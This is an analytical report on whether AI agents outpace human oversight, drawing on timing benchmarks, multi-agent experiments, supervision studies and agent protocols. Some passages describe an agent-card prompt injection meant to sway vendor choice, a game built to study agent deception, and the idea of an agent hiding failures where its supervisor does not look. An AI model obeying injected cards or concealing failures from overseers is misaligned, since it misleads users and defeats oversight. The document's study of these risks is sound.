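A person would need over six minutes to read the ten messages, so nobody could follow any of these negotiations live. The slowest is close to reading speed, at under nine tokens of visible text a second, compared with the 5.3 a person can read. Reading the reasoning as well would take about 38 minutes in total. One negotiation a day does not cross the reading threshold in the routine sense, because a supervisor can catch up afterwards. Reading the messages alone would fill a full day only if there were 76 negotiations.

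Only the fast agents that do no reasoning cross the reaction threshold, and that result depends heavily on the assumed half-second wait. If the wait were Alderson's 1.6 seconds instead, each message would take almost 1.9 seconds and the negotiation 19 seconds. A one-second price lookup before each message would also make these agents too slow. At 53 tokens a second, messages of this length can't cross the threshold at all. After a half-second wait, the agent has time for about 26 tokens, or twenty words, before the threshold.

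All four cases cross the intervention threshold if the tenth message triggers an irreversible payment, because even the slowest pair of agents finishes in under four minutes, well within OpenAI's 30-minute target for an alert. None of them crosses it if a person has to sign before the payment goes through.

If agents write 14 times as fast, the negotiation without reasoning runs 5.6 times as fast, which matches the Cerebras result by coincidence. The negotiation with reasoning runs 11 times as fast, because writing takes up more of the total time. Faster chips therefore help most when agents reason at length. Faster writing can't shorten the ten half-second waits, which add up to five seconds. Even at 4,400 tokens a second, the fastest speed reported for a small model, the negotiation without reasoning would take 5.5 seconds.

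### Acting while the clock runs

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models are quick enough for situations that change while they think. It has 50 tasks, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. In one, the agent has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In another, it steers a moving snake to five apples. The agent receives a screenshot once a second and responds with an action such as clicking, typing or waiting.

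The twelve models were seven ordinary ones, three streaming models that take in a continuous feed, and two decision models that return a structured choice instead of free text. Tang and colleagues ran all of them on a "wall clock", meaning that the website or game keeps changing while the model is answering. The table shows nine of the twelve, with success rates averaged over three runs.

| Model | Seconds per decision, low / high reasoning | Tasks completed, low / high reasoning |
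| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3 / 4.0 | 42% / 43% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.7 / 3.4 | 27% / 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 / 5.7 | 18% / 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.5 / 6.5 | 16% / 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7 / 5.2 | 15% / 13% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (streaming) | 1.6 / 2.2 | 15% / 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.0 / 7.2 | 13% / 7% |
| Jev 1.13 (decision model) | 0.5 | 12% |
| OpenAI Decisions (decision model) | 1.1 | 9% |

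The best single run, by GPT-6 Astra, completed 44% of the tasks. Astra completed only 36% of them in all three of its runs at high reasoning. Only one model, Jev, answered in under a second on average. It attempted only the web tasks, and its percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if Tang and colleagues counted the twenty games as failures. If so, Jev completed about a fifth of the tasks it attempted, still well short of Astra, which took about eight times as long over each decision.

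To find out how much of the failure came from delay, Tang and colleagues ran six of the models under two more clocks, one of which pauses the task while the model thinks. On the paused clock, Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks. On the wall clock they completed only 14% and 24%, because they were too slow for many of the tasks they could otherwise do.

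The token clock moves the task forward by one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, whatever the real speed of the service. At high reasoning, Opus completed 30% on this clock, more than double its result on the wall clock. Part of the difference probably comes from delays due to queues, networks and prefill, which the token clock doesn't count.

Tang and colleagues also varied the token rate, keeping reasoning low. Opus completed 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens a second, 44% at 64, 56% at 128 and 62% when tokens took no time. Going from 64 to 128 gave Opus two thirds of the gain it would have got from going from 64 to unlimited speed, and gave Kimi K3 nearly all of it. They did not test Ultrafast. On tasks like these, a service that generates tokens ten times as fast would probably remove most of the writing delay that affects results, but the wait for the first token would remain.

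People did better than the agents at the games but worse than Astra on the web tasks. The 27 human participants completed 72% of their attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, Astra completed 52.2% and people completed 7.3%, even though Tang and colleagues had designed the tasks to be feasible for humans and let participants read the instructions beforehand without a time limit.

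Some of Astra's advantage on the web comes from the set-up. The agents received a labelled list of everything they could click, and their measured time excluded carrying out each action, while people had to find the button and move the mouse. But the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed time to make sense of unfamiliar rules. A supervisor would have the same difficulty. If an agent takes four seconds per click, a supervisor has plenty of time to press a stop button, but perhaps not enough to work out whether to press it.

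### Why more reasoning can hurt

With the clock paused, all six models did better at high reasoning than at low. Sol, for instance, went from 42% to 58%. With the clock running, six of the nine models that Tang and colleagues tested at both reasoning levels did worse on average at high reasoning, and the other three gained less than 1.5 percentage points.

Longer reasoning produces a better answer, but the situation may have changed by the time the model gives it. On the token clock, an extra 1,000 tokens take almost 16 seconds. During that time a seat can sell out or an obstacle can appear, and the model sees none of the screens in between. Whether longer reasoning helps overall depends on the model. With more reasoning on this clock, Opus's score fell from 44% to 30%, while Kimi K3's rose from 24% to 36%.

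In the board game Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time even though its reasoning included the ten-second limit for each move. It kept rechecking the coordinates of the stones, used 1,501 tokens and answered after 12.5 seconds. Tang and colleagues suggest that how long a model reasons may depend on the difficulty of the question rather than the time available.

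They attribute 19% of the failures they could classify to this kind of overthinking. Another 9% came from missing a change on the screen, and 13% from acting when the model should have waited, or the reverse. GPT-6 Astra classified the failures, although it was also one of the models tested. The three models with a fixed amount of reasoning almost never thought for too long, but 26% of their failures came from misjudging when to act, so cutting out reasoning saves time but doesn't ensure that a model acts at the right moment.

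### Slow agents among fast ones

The tasks in Realtime-Bench test a model under time pressure. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) puts four different models into one game and lets them talk. The game has four rooms, three with food and one that takes a point from the agent. One agent knows which room is bad. An agent scores most by having a food room to itself, so the players have reason both to coordinate and to mislead one another. They get 35 seconds to talk and another 35 to vote for a room, and the game moves on when each period ends, whether or not every agent has acted.

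Casey and colleagues built the game to study deception, but it also directly measures how long leading models take over a turn in a live conversation with one another. GPT-5.6 Terra was the fastest, with a median of 2.4 seconds between seeing the state of the game and completing a turn. Grok 4.6 was the slowest, at 8.7 seconds, so none of the eight models came near the one-second threshold. Each turn could include private notes, a message and code to act in the game, so a message alone would be somewhat quicker.

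Slower models got fewer turns, and their proposals arrived after those of faster models. Terra used a median of 13 turns per game and Grok only 4. Speed had only a weak effect on results. Among agents that did not know which room was bad, the fastest model ended up there in 33% of its games and the slowest in 39%, but the second fastest did so in only 25%. Among agents that knew which room was bad, speed was unrelated to how often they got a food room to themselves.

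However, Casey and colleagues accepted votes for 45 seconds after the announced deadline, without telling the agents, so that slow models would not count as absent. In a separate experiment, they ran a model on their own hardware. One version averaged 18 seconds per call and voted after the deadline in 15 of 49 games. Under the announced rules, it would have lost a point each time. The game also requires only one vote from each agent. Slowness would probably hurt an agent much more in an auction that closes on time and rewards repeated bids.

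Sometimes the best move is to wait, and the delay carries information. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) studies this with *The Mind*, a card game for two players who may not communicate. Each holds cards numbered between 1 and 100, and together they must play them all in ascending order. A long wait by one player suggests that their lowest card is high.

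Yang and colleagues had 150 people and three computer-using agents each play an on-screen card game with simple programs that followed known timing rules. The agents played about as many cards correctly as people did but took much longer to finish. Slow processing does not fully explain the delay, because with some partners the agents hesitated no longer than people. Yang and colleagues think the agents may have waited longer to avoid mistakes. If so, faster hardware alone would not make them play at human speed.

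Models that played in simulated time, through text prompts, did better, and some beat the most efficient human games on both speed and accuracy. But they didn't track time reliably. When Yang and colleagues asked them for a decision every quarter of a second instead of every second, their waiting times changed, as if they were counting prompts rather than seconds. People also learned more from their partners than the models did. With one type of adaptive partner, people's error rate fell from 18.8% in the first third of the game to 12.6% in the last third, while GPT-6 Astra's stayed at about 9.5%.

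Some of the partner programs adjusted their pace to match the delays they observed. They started by allowing half a second for each point of difference between two cards. If an agent took ten seconds over a gap of ten points, the program's update rule would raise the allowance from 0.5 to 0.65 seconds per point, and the program would play its next card more slowly. When agents adapt to one another like this, a slow participant can slow down a faster one.

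## Do many slow agents together outrun the people who supervise them?

Two agents that take ten seconds over each reply are too slow to cross the reaction threshold. But a company can run a thousand such agents at once, and then somebody has to keep track of them all. Serial speed is how fast one agent gets through steps that must follow one another. Aggregate output is the total produced by all the agents running at the same time, and a company can raise it by paying for more agents, without waiting for faster chips.

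In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and had found a new enzyme system, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). If each agent had written continuously at 53 tokens a second, about the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, the team would have produced about 50,000 tokens a second, or about 9,500 times the 5.3 tokens a second that one person reads. The total over 21 hours would come to 3.8 billion tokens, which would take one person about a hundred years to read full-time.

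That is an upper bound, because an agent writes nothing while it waits for a database query, a test run or another agent. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, using about 2 billion output tokens. Each agent averaged 19 tokens a second, roughly a third of the rate assumed above, but the team as a whole averaged 19,400, about 3,700 times as fast as a person reads.

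Adding agents doesn't bring a team closer to the reaction threshold, since each exchange takes as long as before, but it does give a supervisor more actions to watch. If each of 950 agents acts once every ten seconds, the team takes 95 actions a second, or 342,000 in the hour that OpenAI's targets allow between a flag and a pause.

### Which work splits across agents

Amdahl's law applies to teams of agents as it does to faster models, with the number of agents in place of s. If agents can share 90% of a job but must do the other 10% in sequence, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it only 9.9 times as fast.

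Agents can divide a search through a large database almost perfectly, because each can search its own part without the others' results. They can hardly divide the work of finding a fault like the one Torvalds was trying to find, because each test depends on the result of the last. The ten messages of a negotiation also have to come in order, however many agents are available, though a company can run a thousand separate negotiations at once.

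Work on a mathematical proof can be divided among agents more easily than one might expect. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Once an intermediate statement is written precisely, one agent can rely on it while another is still proving it.

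Anthropic published the first complete formalisation in September 2026. Dozens of agents and one researcher spent 11 days on it and wrote 13 million lines of Lean and about 6 billion tokens. Claude's early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The Prove2Me platform solved this. It records how each statement breaks down into smaller ones and shows agents which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Each proof has its own file, so many agents can work without editing the same text.

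The 1,000-agent team worked without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing it. One lead agent assigned parts of the work to 999 helpers, and the agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. They finished about nine times as fast as the first team. But they ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 intermediate results that the first team had already proved.

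Writing a third as many tokens accounted for about a factor of three in that gain. The rest came from an increase in the aggregate rate, from about 6,300 tokens a second to 19,400. A team at least ten times as large therefore wrote only about three times as fast. Hardware limits also interfered when Martin's team tried to run about 100 agents on a single shared machine. The team had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

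The evidence from software is mixed. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes 16 agents that worked on shared code "without active human intervention" and wrote a compiler able to build the Linux kernel. But in *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), the testing company Vals AI had two models build apps, alone and in teams, at two levels of reasoning. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and their scores differed significantly from a single agent's in only one of the four comparisons.

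All of these teams had one owner and one goal. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined requests and results. They do worse with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy, the kind they would meet in an ecosystem with many owners. The largest teams are therefore weak evidence of how well such an ecosystem would work, though they are good evidence of how much agents can write.

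The proof also shows that people can keep control of the result even when they can no longer read the output. Nobody has to read 13 million lines of Lean, because the checker accepts or rejects every step. A person only has to make sure that the final statement and its definitions mean what they should. Lean doesn't check what else the agents did, so in the second experiment a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the actions afterwards. Legal memos and marketing plans have no equivalent of Lean, so somebody still has to read them or decide to trust them.

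### What one company's agents write in a week

The most detailed evidence on ordinary office work comes from Anthropic, a company that makes agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the company by its own employees. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), they used personnel records, logs of agent activity, calendars, Slack messages and the scorecards that hiring managers fill in after job interviews, and they interviewed 17 employees.

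By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive agents, which employees direct in sessions, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). These figures exclude agents that run entirely on their own, as the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 points out in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. When both kinds are counted, agents' hours first exceeded employees' in March, though Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, gives May.

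Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week. Hochstein (2026) gives the figures by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
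| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The agents that engineers and researchers supervise produce ten times as much text as a person can read in a working week, and those supervised by finance staff produce slightly more than a person can read. Lawyers could still read everything their agents write, but that would leave them 14 hours a week for the rest of their job.

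By the study's assumptions, 424 hours of reading is about 8.5 million tokens. A single agent could write about that much in a 40-hour week if it worked at standard speed, about 59 tokens a second, without pausing.

Few engineers would want to read everything a coding agent writes, since much of it is commands, tests and working notes. The Korean summary describes a comparison between 192 engineers who adopted agents and 74 who did not. The adopters added far more code, and engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human-written code. This is only partly reassuring, because people can reverse a mistake only after somebody notices it.

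Anthropic is an unusual company. It sells the agents, it tripled in size within a year, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random, so the adopters may have differed from their colleagues to begin with. Outside researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, because Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. These objections matter most for the claims about productivity and hiring. The reading times come from simple arithmetic on logged output and would be hard to inflate by a factor of ten, though they may still be a poor guide to companies that use agents less.

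### Agents' share of all tokens

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to more than 300 models, has data from far more users. SaaStr, citing OpenRouter's chief operating officer, reports that agents are overtaking people in token use. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analyzed OpenRouter's data and found that by late August 2026 agents were using about five times as many tokens as people, as Mboizi (2026) describes in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*. PPC Land, also citing OpenRouter, reports that agents' use has grown roughly fourteenfold since February.

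These figures count tokens that models read as well as tokens they write, and most of the agents' tokens are text the model has already read, because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step, the model reads 390,000 tokens over 20 steps, of which only 29,000 are new. The rest can be cached tokens, for which the service reuses stored results.

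PPC Land reports that cached tokens make up more than 85% of agents' use and nearly all of its growth relative to people's use. At a ratio of five to one, agents use 500 tokens for every 100 that people use, but fewer than 75 of those 500 are new text, read or written. Agents therefore account for most of the processing on OpenRouter, but the fivefold figure doesn't mean that they write five times as much for people to read.

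OpenRouter also handles only part of the market. When its traffic reached a trillion tokens a day, OpenAI's service for developers was averaging about 8.6 trillion, according to Andreessen Horowitz.

### Who is waiting for whom?

In interactive sessions at Anthropic, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. This finding is consistent with two opposite accounts of how people and agents work there.

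One article describes people overwhelmed by their agents. The employee behind the "army of Claudes" in its title felt surrounded by agents demanding attention. An engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. The share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. One way staff have tried to cope is by using an agent to sort other agents' requests.

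In the other account, people still set the pace because agents stop and wait for them. If waiting for a person takes up 80% of a session, even an infinitely fast model would shorten the session by only a fifth.

The two accounts are right about different thresholds. Engineers cannot read what their agents write, but the agents stop often enough for somebody to step in. The 80% figure is not evidence that this holds for agents in general, because it covers only interactive sessions, in which agents are supposed to stop and ask. If a company moves work to agents that run on their own, its staff lose control of the pace even if the figure for the remaining interactive sessions stays the same.

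A company might want to remove the waits because, by the same numbers, this would make a session five times as fast, a far bigger gain than any faster model could bring. Hochstein fairly objects that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs little because it writes no tokens, and the employee may be doing something more useful in the meantime. The incentive to remove the person is strongest where a late answer loses money.

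### How many agents can one person check?

A simple rule gives the limit for a supervisor who does nothing else:

> number of agents = 60 ÷ (requests per agent per hour × minutes per check)

If each agent makes four requests an hour and each check takes two minutes, an agent needs eight minutes of attention an hour, so one person can keep up with 7.5 agents. Adding agents beyond that produces no more finished work, because the person is busy all the time and the agents wait longer. Queues form even below the limit, because requests arrive at irregular intervals.

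One person can supervise fewer agents when the agents work faster. In the Cerebras test, Ultrafast made GPT-5.6 Sol 5.6 times as fast on office tasks. If an agent that asked for help four times an hour sped up that much and still needed as much help per task, it would ask 22 times an hour, and one person could supervise only 1.3 such agents.

Quicker checks let one person supervise more agents but cover less of each agent's output. A person reads about 635 tokens in two minutes. At the Fermat team's rate of 19 tokens a second, an agent writes about 17,000 tokens in the 15 minutes between requests, so a two-minute check covers less than 4% of them. Cutting each check to 30 seconds would let one person handle 30 agents, but that person would read less than 1% of their output.

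In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, Zehentleitner (2026) reports building a software system in 78 hours with seven agents, one of which coordinated the others, and spending 20 to 24 hours on it personally. That is 15 to 18 minutes of attention per hour for the whole team, compared with 56 minutes under the rule's assumptions. The coordinating agent probably explains part of the difference, because it can answer questions that would otherwise go to a person, but it also leaves the person further from the work. This is one developer's account, and some of the agents may have been idle while the developer slept.

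Under the rule, a supervisor with too many agents could produce the 80% waiting time at Anthropic. With 37 or 38 agents and the same assumptions, each agent would work for 15 minutes and then wait an hour for its turn. But data on how long agents work before they stop show that a person with only one agent could produce the same figure.

### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses how customers use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median run, from when Claude starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. If someone takes three minutes to read the result of a 45-second run and type the next instruction, the agent spends 80% of the time waiting, even though the person is supervising only one agent.

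The ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour makes this explanation less likely for Anthropic's own staff. If those agent hours count only time spent working, each employee needed an average of 30 sessions open during office hours, or seven if they stayed open day and night. If they include waiting, two sessions left open all week would be more than enough. "Hours worked" more naturally excludes waiting, so many employees probably had more agents than they could attend to.

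The longest runs grew quickly. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. Anthropic had found a similar change among its own engineers. Over six months, the number of actions Claude Code took between human inputs rose from about 10 to about 20. By the autumn, the DNA search had lasted 21 hours and the second Fermat proof nearly 29, though these were special projects and not everyday use.

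People also approve fewer actions one by one as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

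That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of vigilance. Someone who approves each action can object when the agent asks, without interrupting it. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to prevent harm.

Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls by agents that customers build on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in fewer of the calls for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

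On these figures, most actions in early 2026 left time for a correction, which is evidence that agents had not generally crossed the intervention threshold by then. But even a small share of irreversible actions could be more than people can handle when the total is large. If 0.8% of the 342,000 actions that 950 agents might take in an hour were irreversible, that would be about 2,700 irreversible actions.

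### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

The capacity rule assumes that a supervisor's last check of the day is as good as the first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) disagree in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarising their position as "Oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that the last check is worse and that the harm to the supervisor can last beyond the working day.

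They argue that a supervisor has to follow an agent's plan, reasoning and tool calls, judge each step as an expert would, and foresee what could go wrong, usually while doing other work. Most requests are routine, so people begin to approve them without paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view.

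Over a longer period, supervisors lose the skills they need because the agent does the work that kept them in practice. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, yet they must still take over in the rare and difficult cases.

Mitchell and colleagues draw some of their evidence from developers' work with agents. Experienced developers in one study treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also became distant from the code they had to review and found even simple problems hard to fix. Less direct evidence includes initial findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity, and research showing that users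 prefer and trust models that agree with them.

The evidence for approval fatigue is fairly strong, since it fits decades of research on automation as well as recent accounts from developers. The evidence for lasting loss of skill among people who supervise agents is weaker, because findings about essay writers may not apply to supervisors, and agents of this kind have not been in wide use long enough to show much about lasting effects.

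Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next supervisor's checks even worse. An agent that could predict what its supervisor would not inspect might also hide its failures there. The loop depends on developers failing to check approvals against an independent measure of quality.

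Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it is working, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it, and Anthropic's experienced users had clearly changed how they supervise.

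Others expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and they propose having people review related actions in a batch. But an explanation only helps a supervisor alert enough to question it, and it can lead people to trust an agent more than they should. Better software also doesn't give tired supervisors time to rest, so Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate supervisors, limit their hours and have them regularly do the work without AI.

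The last objection is that well-aligned agents will not need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human ratings won't reliably produce them if the raters have stopped paying attention. This leaves open whether automated monitors could supervise the agents instead, as they did for most of the second Fermat project.

One of their proposals would help measure the problem as well as reduce it. Employers could plant known errors in an agent's output and record what share a supervisor catches. A drop over a shift would show fatigue, and a drop over months despite proper rest would point to a loss of skill. The test would also show how many agents a person can really supervise, whereas the capacity rule counts only how many requests the person has time to answer.

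## What do direct agent-to-agent protocols change?

Anthropic's agents could coordinate through a shared database because one company ran them all. An agent that needs something from another company's agent has no such shared space, so it has usually had to go through whatever that company built for people, such as a website or a support chat. Agent protocols are shared formats that let two agents find each other and exchange messages directly.

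The best-known agent-to-agent protocol is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into it that August, and the first stable version of A2A followed in March 2026. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), A2A now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body with more than 250 members.

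### From published description to finished task

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a planning agent that hands a job to another company's agent, one it has never dealt with. The job might be to find a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.

The other company (the vendor) publishes a short structured file, called an agent card, at a fixed address on its web domain. The card describes the skills of the vendor's agent in ordinary language, often with sample requests. It also lists the agent's addresses, the connection formats it accepts, and how callers must identify themselves. The planning agent fetches and reads the card, then decides whether to use the vendor. A2A has no search engine, so the planning agent must already know which domain to try, or get the card from a registry or its own developer.

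The vendor can sign its card cryptographically, which lets the planner check who published it and that nobody has altered it. Signing is optional, and a signed description can still be false. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a card for a cryptocurrency agent with the line "Einstein should be the top recommendation" in its description, an apparent attempt to sway any language model choosing between vendors. The model can act on a card without any person seeing it first. A second model can screen cards beforehand. GPT-5.5 caught 89% of the real cards that human reviewers distrusted and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all of the distrusted cards but also flagged 46% of the harmless ones.

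Next, the planner sends its request. The vendor can answer at once with a single message, or it can open a task with an ID. The task goes from "submitted" to "working" and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause if the vendor needs more information or authorisation. A person can step in during these pauses, but the planner may be able to supply what is missing itself.

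By default, the planner's request doesn't return until the task finishes or pauses, which Ghumare considers sensible for a five-second answer but not for a twenty-minute research job. The planner can instead keep a connection open and receive updates as they happen, ask for the status from time to time, or leave an address for the vendor to notify. The route arrives as an "artifact", A2A's term for what a task produces. A2A's support for twenty-minute replies, which stock exchanges don't need, suggests its designers had delegation in mind more than rapid trading.

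Neither agent can see the other's model, memory, tools or plan. Each owner can log all the messages but can read the reasoning of only its own agent, so a supervisor who reads the log afterwards may still not know why the other agent acted as it did.

### Tools and payments

To plan the route, the vendor's agent may need a map service, which it would typically reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. An MCP server lists the operations it offers and runs the ones an agent requests, whereas an A2A agent takes on a whole task and chooses the steps itself, often calling MCP servers along the way.

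Google Cloud and PayPal are developing the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to add a payment layer to A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Shopping and merchant agents discuss products, prices and orders over A2A, and AP2 handles the authorisation to pay, including cryptographic evidence that the user consented. Users keep more control if they approve each purchase, but the agents then have to wait for them. With a budget approved in advance, the agents can spend at their own pace.

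The x402 protocol handles small automatic payments, such as for a single database query. It uses a previously dormant web status code, "402 Payment Required". When an agent asks for a paid resource, the server responds with this code and its payment terms. The agent then signs a transfer of a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a dollar. A company called a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee. An ordinary script can carry out all these steps, so an x402 payment doesn't prove that a language model was involved.

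### What a protocol removes and what it leaves

| Part of the exchange | Through a website or a person | Through A2A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning what the other side offers | Loading and reading pages | About 0.16 seconds to fetch a card from a new contact |
| Making the request | Several seconds per click | 0.01 to 0.07 seconds of overhead per message |
| Waiting for a human reply | Minutes to days | None, unless the other side's owner requires one |
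| Reasoning and writing | Seconds to minutes | Unchanged |
| Tool calls | Depends on the tool | Unchanged |

An agent saves a lot of time by avoiding the website. In tests by Tang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took 3.3 seconds per on-screen decision, even at a low reasoning setting. At that rate, a booking with fifteen clicks and form entries would take about 50 seconds, plus the time for pages to load. Over A2A, the same booking might need only one message. Having software reply instead of a person can save far more time, but the vendor decides whether to do that, since A2A allows automatic replies without requiring them.

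Varshney (2026), in *The Cost of Saying Hello*, measured how long it takes to make contact over a simulated network with a 50-millisecond round trip. With the official software, fetching and checking an A2A card took 61 milliseconds. Connecting to an MCP server took 230 milliseconds under older versions of the protocol and 122 under the July 2026 revision, which needs two exchanges instead of three. An A2A client that had kept the card from an earlier visit was ready in 2 milliseconds. These times exclude logging in and setting up an encrypted connection. Setting up encryption adds two round trips, bringing first contact over A2A to about 160 milliseconds.

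Once agents are in contact, each message adds some overhead. In *The Cost of a Hop*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) timed requests between agents on one computer. With the official A2A software, a request that needed no language model took 32 to 69 milliseconds, mostly to set up the connection. Reusing connections cut this to between 10 and 20 milliseconds. A rival protocol, NLIP, was four to ten times as fast as the standard A2A software on these light requests. When the job included a call to a language model, the relative difference was much smaller because the model accounted for most of the time. The whole pipeline then took about 860 milliseconds with A2A and 780 with NLIP.

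Reducing message overhead further would save little time in the ten-message negotiation described earlier. An overhead of 32 to 69 milliseconds per message would add 0.3 to 0.7 seconds to the total. That is small compared with the fastest version, which took about 8 seconds, and negligible compared with the slowest, which took almost four minutes.

A badly suited protocol can still slow agents down. In *ProtocolBench*, Du, Su and colleagues (2025) found that A2A and ACP were about equally fast under heavy traffic, while ANP and Agora were significantly slower. Sinha and colleagues cite a difference of up to 36.5% in completion time from the same work. Agents using Agora can first agree on a message format in natural language, which Varshney notes can take thousands of tokens. At 750 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens take 2.7 seconds, more than ten times as long as making first contact over A2A.

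Adding a second agent also means more model computation. *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compared a single agent that used tools through MCP with a group of specialists that passed work to one another over A2A. On simple queries, the single agent took 8.9 seconds and the group took 19.8. Protocol overhead is only some tens of milliseconds per message, so most of the 11-second gap presumably came from extra model calls. On complex queries, the group was slightly faster, taking 45.1 seconds compared with 51.8 for the single agent. The single agent had to keep every tool's response in one growing history and used three times as many tokens.

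Protocols may change how agents compare vendors more than how they converse. Varshney calculates that an A2A card listing 50 skills is about 1,300 tokens long. An agent comparing 100 such vendors could fetch the cards in parallel and, on the eight chips in the earlier example, read all 130,000 tokens in about a second. A person would need almost seven hours to read them. The agent can therefore consider options that its owner would be unlikely to have time to review, and the owner may see only the one it picked.

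### Models that exchange internal states

Agents that use these protocols still have to write messages to each other, which is slow. Several research groups have tried to remove this step too. Their methods use the KV cache, the stored context that a model builds up as it reads. When two models communicate in text, one turns its internal state into words, token by token, and the other reads the words to build up an internal state of its own. If the first model could pass on its cache directly, it would not have to write anything.

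Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, do this with two different models. Both read the same question, which takes little time. In each layer, a small additional network uses both caches to compute what to add from the first model's cache to the second's. A gate in each layer, set during training, controls whether the addition is made, because extra information helps in some layers and hurts in others. The second model then writes the answer. Fu and colleagues train only the additional networks and leave both models unchanged.

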